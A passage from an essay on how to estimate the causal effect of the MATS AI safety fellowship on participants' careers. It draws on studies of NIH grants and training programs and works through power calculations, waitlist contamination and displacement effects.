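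The effect may be small because the people NIH turned down didn't stop doing research. Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, suggest that researchers who lose one grant often find money elsewhere. If so, their estimate is the effect of getting an NIH grant when other funders exist, not the effect of being able to do a postdoc at all. An applicant whom MATS turns down can likewise try LASR Labs or Anthropic. But postdoctoral applicants had usually finished a doctorate and knew how to do research, and the grant mainly gave them money, whereas a MATS fellow may be starting out and gets a mentor and a network as well. That could make the effect of MATS larger, though 12 weeks is a short time.

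A training program that brought newcomers into research had a much larger effect. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 medical school graduates who applied to the NIH's Associate Training Programs between 1965 and 1975. It compared those who attended with those who passed the first admission screen but weren't selected, adjusting for measured differences. Those who attended were twice as likely to go into research-focused positions. They also published and won grants at higher rates, according to NBER's summary, *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019).

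The design resembles a comparison of MATS fellows with the program's waitlist, and it has the same weakness. NIH's selectors may have noticed promise that didn't appear in the records, in which case selection explains some of the effect. During the Vietnam War, a place at NIH counted as military service, so many applicants were probably not set on research beforehand. A program can change the career of an undecided doctor more easily than that of someone who has already applied to several AI safety fellowships. The result is perhaps more relevant to BlueDot's course, which takes people at an earlier stage but is far less intensive.

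Azoulay and colleagues also found that the training had a lasting influence on what people worked on: trainees adopted a style of research that connected the laboratory with the treatment of patients, and kept it in their later senior posts. MATS has worried about a similar effect. Rocket and colleagues noted that a program with about 60 fellows, in a field of about 500 technical researchers, could unintentionally steer the whole field by favoring one type of mentor. In that cohort, 52% of the final presentations were about interpretability. Counts of jobs and papers wouldn't show whether the field had too much interpretability research.

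### What one MATS cohort could show

Suppose MATS looked up its summer 2026 fellows and waitlisted applicants two years later and compared the shares working in AI safety. The smallest gap it could expect to detect is

2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the share working in the field and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The 2.8 comes from two conventional choices. The study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power), and only a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists (5% significance). With 120 fellows, 63 waitlisted applicants and a share of 50%, the formula gives 2.8 × √(0.25 × 0.0242), or about 0.22. If half of the waitlisted applicants were in the field, about 72% of the fellows would have to be there before MATS could count on noticing the difference.

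Pooling cohorts helps, though slowly. If every cohort had the same numbers, and MATS continued to run three a year, it could detect the following:

| Cohorts pooled | Time to collect them | Fellows | Waitlisted | Smallest detectable gap |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 4 months | 120 | 63 | 22 points |
| 3 | 1 year | 360 | 189 | 13 points |
| 6 | 2 years | 720 | 378 | 9 points |
| 19 | More than 6 years | 2,280 | 1,197 | 5 points |

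The medical studies give some idea of which row MATS would need. A 20% increase, like the one among NIH postdocs, would raise a 50% placement rate to 60%, and MATS would need five cohorts to detect it reliably. A doubling from 36% to 72%, like the one among the young doctors, would be obvious in a single cohort. These numbers assume that MATS could trace everyone. If it relied on a survey and half of each group answered, the smallest detectable gap in one cohort would rise from 22 points to about 31. A search of public profiles would lose fewer people, since waitlisted applicants have little reason to answer a survey from a program that turned them away.

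Some waitlisted applicants will also get the training anyway. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26% of applicants to the summer 2026 cohort had applied before. Mentors ranked 15% of these returning applicants, compared with 6% of first-timers. Of the 188 ranked applicants whose history MATS knew, 86 had applied before. On the empirical track, returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the mentors and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. These counts don't support MATS's explanation that most of their advantage comes from passing the early stages more often. Mentors evidently like returning applicants, so a good part of any waitlist may be in a later cohort within a year or two, and others will join LASR Labs or a similar program.

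If 30% of the waitlist later had equivalent training and benefited as much as the fellows, the observed gap would be only 70% of the true effect. The program would then have to raise placement by 31 points for the effect to be detectable in one cohort. The usual correction is to divide the observed gap by the difference between the two groups in the share who had the training. If all the fellows and 30% of the waitlist were trained, an observed gap of 14 points implies an effect of 20 points. The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise because the sample is small. An applicant deciding whether to accept a place may prefer the uncorrected figure, because it compares the program with whatever else is available to them. A funder who wants to know the effect of mentored training itself needs the corrected one.

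A comparison of placement rates would also miss an effect concentrated in very few people. One alum told MATS in 2024 that Apollo Research would not exist without the program. If that is true, it may matter more than many ordinary placements, but it would not show up in a comparison of 120 people with 63.

Competition for jobs could also make the gap look too large. Suppose fellows and waitlisted applicants would have had the same placement rate without the program, and the training's only effect was that ten fellows took safety jobs that would otherwise have gone to people on the waitlist. The fellows' rate would rise by 8 points and the waitlist's would fall by 16. That would create a detectable gap of 24 points, but the field would have no more researchers than it would have had without the program. To avoid this problem, MATS could give both groups the same research task a year later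 and use graders who don't know who attended, since one person's good score wouldn't lower anyone else's.
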